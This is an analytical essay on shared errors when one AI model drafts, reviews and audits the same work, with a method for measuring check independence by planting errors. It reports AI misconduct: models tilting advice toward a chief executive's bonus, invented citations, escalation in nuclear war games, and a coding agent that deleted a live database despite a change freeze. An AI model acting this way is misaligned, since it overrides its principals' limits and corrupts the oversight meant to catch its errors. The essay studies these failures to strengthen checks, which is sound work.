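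The department let staff enter patient information into two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The inspectors could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools, so they looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarizing.

Nobody can tell which notes AI helped to write, because the VA doesn't label them. The inspectors searched a safety database that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This offers little reassurance, because the database had no category for AI errors and a safety manager might file one under its effect on the patient. Without records of AI use and AI errors, the VA couldn't estimate how often clinicians missed errors in AI-drafted notes, let alone whether a second tool would miss the same ones.

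The inspectors took error rates from an outside study of AI-written clinical notes. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%, and classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major. Major hallucinations and major omissions were therefore roughly equally common, at about 0.7% and 0.6%.

An appendix describes how the inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat for the same report, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. They used standard, peer-reviewed prompts, compared the output with the source material, and cited only original sources. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the office has also used the tool in audits of healthcare facilities. *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that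 the office used it again in a November 2026 review of patients held involuntarily for mental health treatment.

In the involuntary-holds review, the two uses could involve the same records. Only 48 of 133 facilities tracked such holds, and their methods drew on clinicians' progress notes, among other records. If a clinician's AI-drafted note left out that a patient had asked to leave, no tool could recover this from the note. Copilot Chat could also misread the same facts at both stages. Suppose a patient "agreed to stay" only after hearing that the alternative was a court order. Copilot Chat might describe the stay as voluntary when it drafts the note, and again when an inspector gives it the same records. Comparing the two descriptions wouldn't reveal the error, because they would match.

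There is no evidence that this has happened. The inspectors used Copilot Chat and still wrote a critical report about it. VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines, and the inspectors called the analogy flawed. They recommended that the VA consider the safeguards it already applied to a specialized note-taking tool. But the report was mostly about management, so a tendency to miss errors in individual notes would hardly have affected it. Two sessions of Copilot Chat may also run on different models, since Microsoft can change the model it uses.

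VA OIG may also use AI at an earlier stage of inspections. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes tools that transcribe and summarize recorded interviews for audits and inspections. An inspector who checks Copilot's output against an AI transcript can confirm that the two match, but needs the recording to confirm what the witness said. Neither document states whether inspectors used both kinds of tool on the same inspection.

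### Invented references

Some public reports have cited works that don't exist. Language models are known for producing such citations, and anyone can expose one by looking up the title.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned the review from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent research. The review also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, agreed to repay part of its fee, and disclosed that the work had involved a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did not publicly blame the tool for the errors.

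The errors in Deloitte's report got through at least two checks, Deloitte's own review before delivery and the department's review before publication. Deloitte used a GPT-4o tool on the report that the department had licensed, so the department's reviewers could perhaps have used the same model. But nobody has shown that either review used AI.

Two months earlier, a White House commission on children's health had published a report with the same kind of fault. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources didn't seem to exist. The Washington Post then found that some of the reference links contained text that ChatGPT adds to its citations, which suggests that someone used AI for at least the references. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version. Any review the report had before publication missed these errors, but it is not publicly known who did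 that review or whether they used AI.

Both cases are therefore evidence that review failed, but not that the models' errors were correlated. They may not involve a blind spot, since a reviewer who focused on the references would probably have found the problem, as one AI session did with Song's manuscript.

### How two counts agreed on 932

The satellite-catalogue error that Rovai describes is much better documented, because Rovai helped build the pipeline and later traced almost every wrong figure. People wrote the software, so the case is an example of errors with a common cause that did not involve AI.

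The pipeline compared two public lists of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's satellite catalogue and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). In August 2026 each covered about 70,000 objects. Among other things, the pipeline counted the objects for which the two lists disagreed about whether they were still in orbit. It did this once directly from the catalogue files and once by turning the catalogues into a database of 2.3 million linked statements and querying that, which took over an hour. Both methods gave 932. Rovai admits that the agreement was persuasive partly because of the effort involved.

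Each GCAT record covers one phase of an object's flight and has a status code for the event that ended that phase. The pipeline's builders inferred the codes' meanings from the data instead of reading GCAT's definitions. They listed the codes they took to mean "gone" and treated every other code as "still in orbit." The spacecraft Gemini 8, for example, docked with another vehicle in 1966 and later landed. GCAT's record ends at the docking and CelesTrak's includes the landing, so the pipeline counted a contradiction although both catalogues were right.

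Of the 932 supposed disagreements, 640 involved docking or some other transition, and another 57 involved explosions or collisions. Both routes imported the same list of codes, so they shared all of these mistakes.

A separate validation step also gave no evidence that the pipeline's counts were right. It returned 3,564 problems, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but it examined the same database and selected the same objects, so its total would have matched no matter how wrong the counts were.

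Two other counts were also wrong. The pipeline reported that 900 objects were missing from GCAT, but it had never loaded one of GCAT's four main files, which contained 278 of them. The other count was too high by ten. Comparing the two routes could not have revealed either error.

The software didn't flag a problem. Someone went over the results again because they "felt thin", and then read GCAT's definitions. The correction reduced the count from 932 to 261, which was also wrong. The correction treated explosions and collisions as the end of an object, but GCAT often lists a later phase for the object or a piece of it. For example, the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, but GCAT lists later phases of both in orbit. Those phases were in a file that the pipeline had never read. Using that file removed 42 objects and added one, bringing the count to 220.

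By then Rovai had built three new checks in response to the first error, and none of them flagged the 42 objects. One listed all 42 in a table, but Rovai read the table as confirmation of the corrected count. Rovai doesn't regard 220 as final either. A second reading based on another GCAT file gives 219, and the two counts share 208 objects.

### Asking AI models for an independent check

Rovai then tested whether AI models would have written a better second route. He gave three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, the original faulty code and asked for another program to count the disputed objects. Each model answered each of five versions of the request five times, producing 75 programs.

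| Request | Programs that returned 932 |
|---|---|
| Write a second count | 15 of 15 |
| Write an "independent" count | 15 of 15 |
| Write one without sharing any code | 13 of 15 |
| Write an "independent" count, with GCAT's definitions supplied | 15 of 15 |
| Write one without sharing any code, with GCAT's definitions supplied | 14 of 15 |

Of the 75 programs, 72 repeated the error. One returned 0 because it couldn't read the file properly. The other two, both by Opus, stopped without giving a count. One of them stopped at undocumented codes that had little to do with the main error. The other was the only program of the 75 that would have exposed the error, because its own check listed every unclassified status code, including those for docking, explosions and collisions.

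Two programs can return the same total while counting different objects, so Rovai also ran the programs on an invented catalogue. In it, each combination of a status code and a CelesTrak entry appeared a different number of times (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Each total could therefore come from only one set of combinations, as 5 can only be 1 + 4. All 72 programs counted the same combinations as the faulty code, on this test or, in one case, on the real files.

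Lack of information doesn't explain the result, because 29 of 30 programs still returned 932 when the models had GCAT's definitions. One Opus program included accurate notes on what the codes for explosions and collisions meant, but still put both in the same category as before. A Sonnet program that, according to its own description, "re-derives the GCAT status taxonomy straight from the phase documentation" also returned 932.

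The models may well have copied whatever rule they were shown, right or wrong. An earlier run of the experiment supports this, although it went wrong because Rovai's paraphrase of the faulty code in the prompt accidentally avoided the main error. The paraphrased rule counted an object only when its code clearly meant "gone" or "in orbit". That rule gives 208, and the later check against the objects' full histories confirmed all 208. The models reproduced this figure too, in 19 of the 20 programs that were free to share code.

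In that case the 932 was mostly a propagated error. To find out whether these models also share a blind spot, Rovai would have needed a group that saw GCAT's definitions but not the faulty code. If most of that group had also arrived at 932, the cause would be the way the models read the definitions. Without that group, the experiment can't show whether the error was propagated or came from a shared blind spot. The case resembles the four-stage arithmetic pipelines described earlier, in which one model did worse when it could see a faulty message, even though it could also see the original problem.

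The request was also somewhat ambiguous. Programmers normally reuse a definition instead of writing a second version, so the request could reasonably be read as covering only the counting, not the definition. No model received the file needed to reach 220, and none could look anything up. The experiment covers one task and one model family, so 72 of 75 isn't an estimate of how often AI checks fail in general.

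A manager would still have had trouble telling the programs from real checks, because they had new names and structures, and some cited the documentation. Similarly, if a ministry gives its AI auditor the briefing along with the evaluation and asks for an independent figure, the auditor might return 31, with a correct page reference to the table.

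## How shared errors could cause very large failures

No public record describes a catastrophe in which an AI model's mistake got through an organization's checks because the checks used the same model. The case that one could happen rests on arguments and simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but adds that evidence from systems in use is limited.

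### From a misreading to a disaster

Suppose a new disease is spreading and a country's laboratories run short of test kits. Confirmed cases fall from 400 a day to 250 because the laboratories are testing fewer people. The health ministry's AI model was trained on reports in which falling case numbers usually meant a shrinking outbreak, so the model writes that the outbreak is receding. It also summarizes a call with the laboratories and leaves out a director's remark about the kits. A new session of the same model checks the report against the case figures, which match, and the minister lifts the restrictions. Infections have been rising for two weeks by the time hospital admissions reveal the mistake.

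This disaster requires five conditions: the model misreads an unusual situation, the later stages misread it the same way, no objection reaches the minister, the stakes are high, and there is too little time to reverse the decision. By the chain rule, the probability of the disaster is the product of each condition's probability given the ones before it.

Suppose such a shortage occurs once in ten years and the model misreads it half the time. The reviewing session misses 90% of those misreadings, objections fail to reach the minister half the time, and one in five of the resulting decisions does irreversible harm. The ministry can then expect a disaster about once in 220 years. With an independent reviewer who misses 30% of the misreadings, the figure would be about once in 670 years, so sharing the model triples the risk. If sharing the model affected only the review, it could raise the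 risk at most 3.3-fold, because the worst reviewer would miss 100% of the misreadings instead of 30%.

Of these steps, the evidence is strongest for the one in which later stages repeat the misreading. The measured error agreement and the handoff experiments both support it, although that evidence comes from exam questions and small tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists failure on unfamiliar inputs among the known weaknesses of AI systems, but nobody knows how often a current model would misread a real emergency, because there are few emergencies to test it on.

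Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when copies of a model fail together, a human overseer sees the same confident, unanimous agreement as when they succeed. It recommends treating unanimity in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning. But ministries also get information from outside. Doctors with full wards will complain whatever is in the situation report, and journalists will print it. It is more plausible that nobody objects when a decision is secret or takes only hours. Even then, some of the people involved may resist a wrong recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports less automation bias in a US Military Academy group than in the general public.

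A shared model can raise the stakes of a decision if many organizations use it, although high stakes and short deadlines mostly come from the decision itself, whoever advises on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI agents, puts three developers' share of the market at 80% and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every product built on its models. It also notes that the flaw might not spread that far, because each developer maintains several model families with different weaknesses. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that a single British financial firm can't see how many others depend on the same model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts the concern more broadly, arguing that societies have been resilient because their many institutions tended to fail for unrelated reasons.

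### Why good averages can hide the danger

If twenty regional health offices each make one decision a month, and each is wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, they make one error a month on average, and the chance that all twenty fail together is practically zero. If they all then adopt a shared model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the average falls to 0.4 errors a month, but all twenty offices fail together in 2% of months.

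Whether the shared model is an improvement depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. If twenty failures do twenty times the damage of one, the shared model reduces average damage by 60%. But offices often cover for each other, which becomes harder when many fail at once. Hospitals elsewhere can take patients from one failing region, though not from twenty. If damage grows with the square of the number of failing offices, average damage is about four times as high with the shared model as with independent offices. The model would have to be wrong less than 0.5% of the time to do as well as they do.

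The offices' own records might not show this for years. The shared model has a 48% chance of running for its first three years without a failure, whereas the independent offices would have made about 36 errors in that time.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how shared errors affect the capital a firm should hold against its AI agents' losses. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each requires $153 because losses partly average out. If all 256 share a base model, each requires $782. Agents that always failed together would require $2,245 each, so agents that share a base model still have a good deal of independence.

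*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay hosted by Cambridge's business school, simulated an organization of 200 employees who increasingly defer to AI. The AI is reliable in most quarters, but in 8% of quarters a shock hits the organization and, at the same time, the AI becomes competent at fewer tasks. Average errors were 38% lower than with no AI, but losses in the worst quarters (the 99th percentile) were 56% higher.

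Much of this result follows from the assumption that the AI gets worse when its errors would do the most harm. That is plausible, since unusual conditions are both dangerous and unlike the training data, but Hatmi doesn't measure it. The 8% comes from the rate of catastrophic failure among large IT projects, which has no obvious connection to how often a model misreads a crisis. Hatmi calls the simulation "a stress test, not a forecast."

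In another version, the employees are better than the AI at tasks outside its competence but defer to it anyway. Average errors then rise too, by 23%, while apparent productivity still grows by 18%. A manager could see the problem in this version by tracking errors, but not by tracking output.

### Harm without a crisis

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions in ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be more accurate than the human evaluators,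 and each firm can do better by using it whatever the other does, yet both firms would hire better people if neither used it.

If the second firm has a person make a new ranking, that person may notice a candidate the first evaluator overlooked, but if both firms share a ranking, the second firm just gets the next candidate on the list.

In a simple example, two firms hire from three candidates, only one of whom is good. The rankings of the candidates follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. Human evaluators rank the good candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. One of the firms hires the good candidate 88.4% of the time if both use human evaluators and 87.7% of the time if both use the algorithm, so sharing the more accurate algorithm lowers the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

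Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach by each pursuing its own interest. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad." Their proof requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. If advice can violate this condition without restriction, there is no limit on how much worse the firms' arrangement can be. A model that usually misreads a certain kind of emergency would violate the equivalent condition, so the limit may not hold in the cases that matter most here.

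Both theorems concern average quality among firms competing for the same people. A ministry's drafter and auditor don't compete, so the theorems are more relevant to many organizations choosing the same model than to one organization using it at every stage.

### One model that builds, defends and attacks software

Software security resembles the decision pipeline more closely. Some people write a program, others harden and monitor it, and others attack it to find weaknesses. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that one family of models increasingly does all three jobs. If a model tends to write a certain flaw because the pattern is common in its training data, it will also tend to overlook the flaw in review and write no test for it.

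Attackers make the problem worse because they can trigger shared errors deliberately. An attacker can search for an input that a model misreads and use it against every organization that relies on that model, even if the input is rare in normal use. An attacker who plants bad examples in public code could also corrupt how a model writes, reviews and tests code all at once, since the model learned all three from public code.

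Ghanem calls the claim about all three jobs a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it. The nearest evidence Ghanem cites comes from Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

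In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws, along with 18 real ones that nobody had known about. A company that previously did little testing would probably be safer with a shared model than without one.

### Shared dispositions

The health ministry's model made a mistake that a correct reading of the figures would expose. A *shared disposition* is a tendency to lean the same way on many questions, such as telling superiors what they want to hear or preferring force to concession. A document shaped by it may contain no false sentence for a reviewer to find. If one model handles every stage, each stage leans the same way, and small shifts can add up.

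*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether eight models tend to favor their superiors. The models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the forecast was $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus. The instructions told every model to be objective. They differed only in who received the advice and in two sentences on whether the model answered to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

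When the bonus was at stake, models answering to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for models answering to the board and 4.3% for those answering to the auditor. The difference between the chief executive and auditor groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), but the difference between the chief executive group and the other two combined was significant. Five of the eight models clearly showed the effect. In a follow-up with four models, the recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own boss and by 4.2 when it went to another executive.

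Most of these models served the boss's interests, even though a model has no career to protect. The auditor's 4.3% may be the more troubling number for a pipeline, because it suggests that a model in an auditing role could lean the same way as the model it audits. Some of that lean may be an ordinary business response to an income shortfall.

Flattery seems to distort people's decisions less than one might expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made 30 kinds of decisions, from investing to sharing money. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and accuracy improved on tasks with a right answer.

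This is only partly reassuring for an organization worried about correlated errors, because advice that brings people's views together also makes their errors more alike when it is wrong.

### AI advice in simulated nuclear crises

A disposition to escalate could do the most damage in a nuclear crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across all 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

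Time pressure appeared to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios also differed between the two groups. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a rule of the game randomly made its chosen action more extreme. All the players were AI models, so the games don't show whether people would have done better.

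Models showed much more restraint when answering single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions based on 151 scenarios, five times each. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in under 2%. When asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time, so models can also share a disposition towards restraint.

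These results suggest that models are not uniformly aggressive. In crises, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly. Individual models were also inconsistent, and on average all five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of crisis questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put the same decision to nine models in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

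A model can be inconsistent and still have a disposition, though. If one model threatens nuclear force in 22% of its answers and another does so in 8%, each session with the first is nearly three times as likely to lean toward such threats, even if two sessions often disagree. A government that used the first model to draft options, summarize the discussion and review the advice would have that higher likelihood at every stage.

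### Would a better model be safer?

A good enough shared model could prevent more disasters than it causes. If two human reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous errors and their misses correlate at 0.25, both miss 8%. Two copies of a model that always miss the same errors would still be safer if they missed only 5%. A ministry that kept the human reviewers for their independence would suffer some disasters that the model would have prevented.

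The comparison has to use miss rates for emergencies, however, but organizations mostly know the rates for ordinary cases. Suppose one case in 100 is an emergency. The model errs in 1% of ordinary cases and 90% of emergencies, while people err in 5% of ordinary cases and 40% of emergencies. Overall, the model is wrong 1.9% of the time and people are wrong 5.4% of the time. The model therefore looks nearly three times as reliable as people, even though it is more than twice as likely to fail in an emergency.

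Better models may also be worse backups for each other, as the exam results suggested. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

People also make correlated errors without AI. Hatmi recalls that Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates on its staff, lost $4.6 billion in four months in 1998 after its experts had converged on the same strategies. Ten years later, banks across the financial system relied on the same risk models, and those models failed. A shared AI model might do no worse than these institutions.

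Ghanem replies that human checkers don't have to be independent of each other, as long as they tend to catch the errors a model makes. People and models learn in very different ways, so their errors probably overlap less than those of two copies of the same model. This fits the correlations of 0.43 between radiologists and mammography software and 0.92 between two copies of a language model, though the tasks were very different. These figures don't show how much the errors of a particular group of officials would overlap with those of a particular model.

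Shared faults also have an advantage, because a developer or user who finds one can fix it everywhere. Changing the habits of officials in many different offices would take far longer. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one small model played eight nations in a 14-day war game. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words, which asked the model to think about de-escalation, cut the average escalation score by 57% and reduced nuclear actions, which were already rare, to zero.

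Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so some of the restraint could be passivity. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers also cut the score by 48%, but it made the runs more alike. In a pipeline, one session would then be less likely to catch another's error. A fix that reaches everyone at once can also be a shared cause of failure. In July 2024, a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes.

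Fixing a fault after it has caused a failure does not help if nobody can undo the failure. Ghanem describes an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite a declared freeze on changes. A stored snapshot brought the data back, and the company's vendor could then build better safeguards. The damage from a nuclear strike cannot be reversed this way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* similarly argues that being able to reverse other actions, however easily, cannot replace the review needed to prevent an irreversible one.

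For irreversible decisions, the promise to fix shared faults therefore helps only if tests reveal the faults beforehand. The arguments about better models and human failure still apply, because a model might misread fewer nuclear warnings than tired officers do. But a government would need to know how both perform on false warnings that look real, and it couldn't learn that from years of accurate routine briefings.

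## Ways to keep checks independent, and how to test them

The wrong figure in the bus-pass briefing could reach the auditor because the report's writer copied it, because the model misread the evaluation a second time, or because a reviewing session of the same model failed to flag it. To prevent this, an organization can change the model that does the check, the information or method used for the check, or the person responsible for it, but none of these changes addresses all three routes.

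| What differs | Copied error | Repeated misreading | Failed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Helps only if the new model gets the source | Helps if it reads the source differently | Helps if it misses different errors |
| The information | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps if the reviewer lacked only the source |
| The method (fixed rules) | Helps with figures taken from the source | Helps if a rule covers the error | Helps if a rule covers the error |
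| The person | Helps if she reads the source | Helps if she reads it correctly | Helps if she has the expertise |

### A second model, chosen by what it misses

The review experiments found that a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's errors, so it makes more sense to choose a different model by comparing errors than by switching developers. The ministry collects drafts in which specialists have found mistakes, gives them to several candidate models, and picks the one that catches the most errors that the ministry's present check misses. That could be another model from the same developer.

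A second model requires another contract, security approval and set of instructions to maintain, and the ministry has to repeat the comparison when either model changes. The evidence for this remedy is moderate. Mixed pairs did better on average, but some gained nothing, and nobody has tested them in a full pipeline.

### Back to the evaluation

A reviewer can start with the eighty-page evaluation and open the briefing only after working out what the pass achieved. The engineering association IEEE (2005) similarly recommends, in its standard on checking software, that independent reviewers "formulate [their] own understanding of the problem." Access to the source has the best experimental support of any defense against copied errors, although the experiments used small models and simple tasks.

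The main drawback is the reading time, which the ministry can reduce by checking selectively. According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, the independent teams that check the agency's software are orders of magnitude smaller than the development teams. They rank the software's functions by risk and concentrate on the riskiest. The ministry could trace only the three or four figures that a recommendation depends on, and for the bus pass these would certainly include the 31.

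Someone has to choose those figures, though. NASA's reviewers decide for themselves what to examine. If the ministry instead asks the drafting model to list the important claims, the list will leave out whatever the model missed.

### Arithmetic in place of another reading

A short program could take the two employment rates from the evaluation's table, subtract 29 from 31, and reject any sentence in the briefing that gives the pass's effect as anything other than 2 in 100. It costs almost nothing to run and applies the rule the same way every time. In the handoff experiments, such programs caught most false numbers when their reference values were correct.

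But somebody has to foresee the error and write the rule. The program won't detect that the two pilot districts started with more vacancies. An AI model may also have to find the two rates in the table for the program, and it could misread them. Separate rules can also share a cause of error, as the two satellite counts did when they imported the same list of codes.

Nuclear regulation relies on differences in method. A US design rule, quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff guidance *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), requires two independent systems for controlling a reactor's chain reaction. The systems must use "different design principles," and one must use control rods.

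Different methods can still fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues (2026) in which three programs used different statistical techniques to sort cases from computer security and hospital readmissions. The programs erred together about 3.5 times as often as independent programs would have. Some cases were presumably hard for any technique using those records.

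### An opinion on file before the briefing

In the bus-pass case, an official who hasn't seen the briefing would receive the evaluation and be asked what the pass changed, and compared with what. She writes a two-sentence answer with a page number and sends it to a colleague, so that nobody can revise it later. Then she opens the briefing and lists every difference between it and her answer. For each one, she records which version she now accepts and why, and the colleague reviews those differences.

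Helming and Marsh say officials should mark every idea that they added after using the chatbot. Before clearing a document, the approver should see which prompts the officials used, what they checked and what changed as a result. Managers should plan time for this even under pressure. If several colleagues used chatbots and came back with similar answers, the team should treat the similarity as "shared influence" instead of agreement.

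Officials are often right to change their minds after reading the briefing, so the ministry should measure both the changes that correct mistakes and those that introduce them. Suppose an official judges 100 cases with known answers and gets 70 right alone. After reading the AI's briefing she gets 78 right, because she corrects 14 mistakes and abandons 6 correct answers. The advice helped overall, but it also led her to accept 6 errors that she had avoided on her own. A colleague who reviews all 20 changes may recover some of those 6 correct answers.

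This is probably the most expensive remedy, because a trained person has to read the source before every decision. A ministry might reserve it for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse. The evidence for it is weaker than its appeal suggests. In earlier experiments, people who decided first relied less on an AI's advice, but relying less on advice doesn't always reduce errors. Helming and Marsh illustrate their procedure with an invented dialogue in which the manager still suspects that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist.

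### Planting 200 errors

An organization can measure how much a second check adds by putting known errors into drafts. The ministry takes 400 old briefings that specialists have confirmed as sound and plants one error in each of 200. It mixes all 400 into the normal queue and runs two checks on them, neither with access to the other's results. The testers keep a sealed list of the errors and remove the altered briefings before anyone can use them.

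Testers should use a fixed answer key to determine whether a check found the planted error, because an AI grader with its own blind spots could make two checks look more alike than they are.

Suppose each check misses 40 of the 200 errors:

| | Second check catches | Second check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check catches | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| First check misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

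Each miss rate is 20%, so independent checks would both miss 200 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 errors. These two both miss 30, or 15%. The correlation between their misses is

φ = (0.15 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.11 / 0.16 ≈ 0.69.

The second check misses 20% of all errors but 75% of those the first missed. Adding it reduces the number of errors that get through from 40 to 30, whereas an independent check would have reduced it to 8.

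Without the sealed list, the ministry could easily believe that almost no errors had got through. It might estimate the total number of errors the way biologists estimate an animal population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second. This method multiplies the numbers of errors the two checks caught and divides by the number both caught, which gives 160 × 160 / 150 ≈ 171. The checks found 170 different errors between them, so only about one would seem to remain, when there are actually 30. The estimate is too low because the method assumes the checks catch errors independently, and correlated checks catch more of the same errors than independent ones would.

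The same drafts can help the ministry choose between possible second checks. Suppose it tries a copy of the first model and two different models:

| Second check | Errors it misses | Errors both checks miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 40 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Different, somewhat weaker | 60 | 22 | 0.27 |
| Different, much weaker | 140 | 30 | 0.05 |

The somewhat weaker model is the best choice, although on its own it misses more errors than the copy does. The much weaker model is almost uncorrelated with the first check, but both checks would miss as many errors with it as with the copy. The ministry should therefore choose by the number of errors that both checks miss, and use φ to help explain the result.

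### How many errors are enough

Two hundred errors are enough to show that the checks aren't independent. Independent checks with these miss rates would have less than a 3% chance of missing 13 or more of the same errors, and here both missed 30. Measuring how much the second check adds is harder because only the 40 errors that the first check missed can be used. The second check missed 30 of those 40, so its true miss rate on such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Narrowing that range to about 5 percentage points either way would take about 290 misses by the first check, which means planting over 1,400 errors.

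The better the first check is, the fewer errors it misses, and the harder it is to estimate how often the second check misses those same errors. If the first check misses only 10 of 200 errors and the second misses 7 of those 10, the second check's true miss rate on such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

Planting several errors in one briefing reduces the number of briefings needed, but each error provides less information because a reviewer who skims a page may miss every error on it. If misses in the same briefing have a correlation of 0.2, 200 errors planted five to a briefing provide about as much information as 111 errors planted in separate briefings.

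Many organizations would rather run such tests continuously, with a few planted errors each week. A manager who checks the results every week and stops when they look good will tend to stop on a lucky streak, and the usual margins of error don't allow for that. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a statistical test that stays valid no matter when monitoring stops. They also kept one pair of agents the same in every version of their experiment, and that pair's results didn't change significantly in any of fifteen comparisons. A ministry trying out new reviewers could also keep one pair the same. If the overlap changes for that pair too, the drafts or the planted errors have probably changed.

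### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors can be too easy to catch, because an altered figure often clashes with a total or a growth rate elsewhere in the text. When a model makes a natural error, it usually writes the rest of the text to fit that error. The briefing's sentence about the 31, for example, contradicts nothing else on the page.

Planted errors can also be too hard to find. If a tester changes 29 to 28, no reviewer could find the error without the evaluation, and a drafting model might rarely make such an error.

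The biggest problem, as described earlier, is that a copy of the drafting model may miss far more natural errors than planted ones. Using an AI model to invent the planted errors biases the test further, because they include only the kinds of error the model comes up with.

The best errors to plant are therefore ones the model has already made. Specialists keep a file of the mistakes they have found in the model's drafts, and the testers put those mistakes back in their original wording. The file will be short at first if people have been correcting errors without recording them, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed. Specialists would need to check a random sample of finished briefings against their sources to find some of those. Suppose they examine 100 briefings and find 12 errors, 9 of which the AI check had passed. With so few errors, the true miss rate could be anywhere from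 about 47% to 91%, but even 47% is more than twice the 20% measured with planted errors.

### What existing rules mean by independence

Most rules on independence concern who the checkers are, whom they answer to and who pays them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies to replace the 2011 guidance, defines *effective challenge* as critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. An AI reviewer has no standing of its own, so a person with authority would have to act on its objections.

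The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, which is close to the problem of correlated errors. But it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving," so banks must choose their own controls for language models. The guidance is not enforceable in itself. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies expected to request information about AI models, including generative ones.

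Rules for financial auditors focus on conflicts of interest, including *self-review*, in which auditors judge their own work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rule, for example, considers whether a service would put accountants in the position of auditing their own work. Same-model review looks a lot like self-review. But on an ordinary reading, the rule applies to the audit firm and its people, so an auditor who used the same AI model as the client's accountants would not be reviewing the audit firm's own work.

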